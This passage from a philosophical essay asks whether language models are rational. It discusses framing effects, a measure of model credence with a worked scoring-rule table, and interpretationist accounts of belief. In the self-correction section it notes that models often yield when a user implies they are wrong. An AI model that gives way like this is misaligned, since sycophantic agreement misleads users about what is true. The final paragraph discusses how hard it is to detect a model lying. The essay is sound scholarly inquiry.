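The point about copying is a weaker objection to the parity reply, which says only that the biases don't count against agency. Where the biases came from doesn't settle whether they do, since someone who picked up a superstition from their parents can still reason. A model that learned from human conversations to treat numbers in questions as hints may even have learned a habit that often works, along with the mistakes it causes.

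### Noticing and correcting a mistake

People usually revise their answers when they see that two versions of a problem are equivalent, which is a large part of the case for calling them rational despite framing effects. The parity reply would be stronger if models could do the same.

Most of the evidence described so far concerns warnings given before the model answers. Some warnings reduced an effect, while others did nothing or made it slightly worse. But such instructions often fail with people too, as they did with the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

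A closer parallel would let the model answer first, then show it both wordings and ask whether it wants to change its answer. A revised answer alone wouldn't be enough, because models often give in when a user implies that they are wrong. The experiment would also need pairs of prompts that look equivalent but aren't. If the model revised its answer in 80% of cases when the experimenter correctly said that two descriptions were equivalent, and in 75% when the experimenter said so falsely, it would mostly be agreeing with the experimenter. If the second figure were 10%, we would have good evidence that the model could tell whether the claim was right.

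Even a good result would leave a difference in memory between people and models. A person who has understood the disease problem may recognize it next year, but a model that corrects itself in one conversation will usually make the same mistake in the next, unless the correction is in its prompt or its developers train it further. This makes a model's corrections less useful, but they may still be responses to reasons, since people with severe amnesia can follow an argument and then forget it.

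### Which models are subject to norms of rationality?

Both the argument and the reply leave open whether models have any rational agency. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) approaches this question by distinguishing two ways of not being rational. Something is irrational if norms of rationality apply to it and it violates them, as when a person holds contradictory beliefs. It is arational if the norms don't apply to it at all, as with a toaster.

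If a model is arational, a framing effect that leads it to answer equivalent questions differently may be inconvenient, but it isn't a failure of reason. Calling the model irrational assumes that it is the kind of thing that ought to be consistent.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether the norms apply depends on how developers trained the model. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective even if it is useful. But if a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states succeed when they help it predict the next token, even if the text is false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. The text it learned from is also full of contradictions, so there is no reason to demand that its answers be consistent.

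Later training can change this. If people reward a model for true answers, its internal states may acquire the function of being true, and could then count as beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the model ought to avoid them. Hofweber and colleagues raise the worry that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which is sometimes false.

They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. Ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, then do the same for all the ways of saying no. The strength of belief, or credence, is

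*cr*(*p*) = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

If a model assigns 60% probability to forms of "yes", 20% to forms of "no" and the rest to replies like "I can't answer that", its credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

Suppose this is the model's credence that a startup will succeed, and that the same method gives 0.40 for the claim that it will fail. The two add up to 1.15, although exactly one of the claims must be true. A standard argument shows what is wrong with this. Score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so that a lower total is better. Compare the model's credences with 0.675 for success and 0.325 for failure, which add up to 1:

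| | Score if the startup succeeds | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.40 | 0.2225 | 0.9225 |
| 0.675 and 0.325 | 0.2113 | 0.9113 |

The consistent pair does better whatever happens. This gives a model a reason to avoid the inconsistency if it aims at the truth, but not if it only predicts text.

It is harder to say whether a real model that gives inconsistent answers is irrational. Its developers first trained it to imitate inconsistent text and later to be truthful, so its inconsistency may be a failure of reason or an accurate imitation of that text. To distinguish these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text whose consistency researchers can control.

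They are more sceptical about whether models rationally change their beliefs. Developers can alter a model's beliefs by training it further or editing its internal values directly, but these changes aren't responses to evidence. They also find it unclear what would count as evidence for a system that can't perceive the world. If this were also true of prompts, no prompt could give a model evidence, and the premise that prompts mostly work without reasons would be true almost by definition.

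But Hofweber and colleagues also say that people get evidence from what others tell them, and prompting a model looks much more like telling a person something than like editing their brain. A model can compare a statement in a prompt with the rest of the prompt and with what it learned in training. This doesn't prove that prompts are evidence for models, but a model's lack of perception alone seems a poor reason to deny it.

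### Beliefs as the best explanation of behavior

Another approach, interpretationism, pays less attention to how a system came about. On this view, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) associates the view with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett and applies it to language agents, programs that store a model's observations and plans as sentences and use them to decide what to do next. The behavior of one group of agents would be very hard to explain without mentioning their goal of holding a Valentine's Day party.

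On this view, sensitivity to irrelevant features matters because it weakens such explanations. If we can predict a model's advice from what it seems to believe about the odds and want for the user, we have some reason to attribute those beliefs and desires to it. The explanation is worse if we also need to know whether the prompt mentioned success or failure, and if we could predict the advice from the punctuation alone, beliefs and desires would add nothing.

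People also fit this description imperfectly. We can predict most of what our friends do from what they want and believe, but not always how they will answer the disease problem. An interpretationist can therefore accept that some prompts bypass a model's reason and still think the model is able to reason. Smolin and Wilder's results give this view some support, because a model's stated probabilities predicted many of its decisions quite well.

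Lederman and Mahowald point out, however, that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that the view attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers a more demanding standard, on which an internal state counts as a belief only if it is generally accurate, fits with the system's other beliefs, occurs across different subjects and helps produce the system's output. A model whose credences in success and failure add up to 1.15 does badly on the second condition, at least on that question.

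Someone who thinks models can't reason at all would need a different argument, such as that a system with only text as input can't understand prompts about the outside world. Goldstein and Levinstein try to answer that objection, though they don't consider the evidence for minds in language models decisive.

Explaining a model's behavior by its beliefs and desires is also difficult in practice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares models with animals. We know roughly what a dog wants, so when it heads for an unattended plate, we can infer that it believes the plate has food on it. We know much less about what a model wants, if it wants anything. We can also catch a person in a lie when their actions contradict their words, but a model that only answers questions has no separate actions to compare. If it recommends the startup after one wording and rejects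 it after another, we may have no other behavior to show which answer, if either, reflects what it believes.
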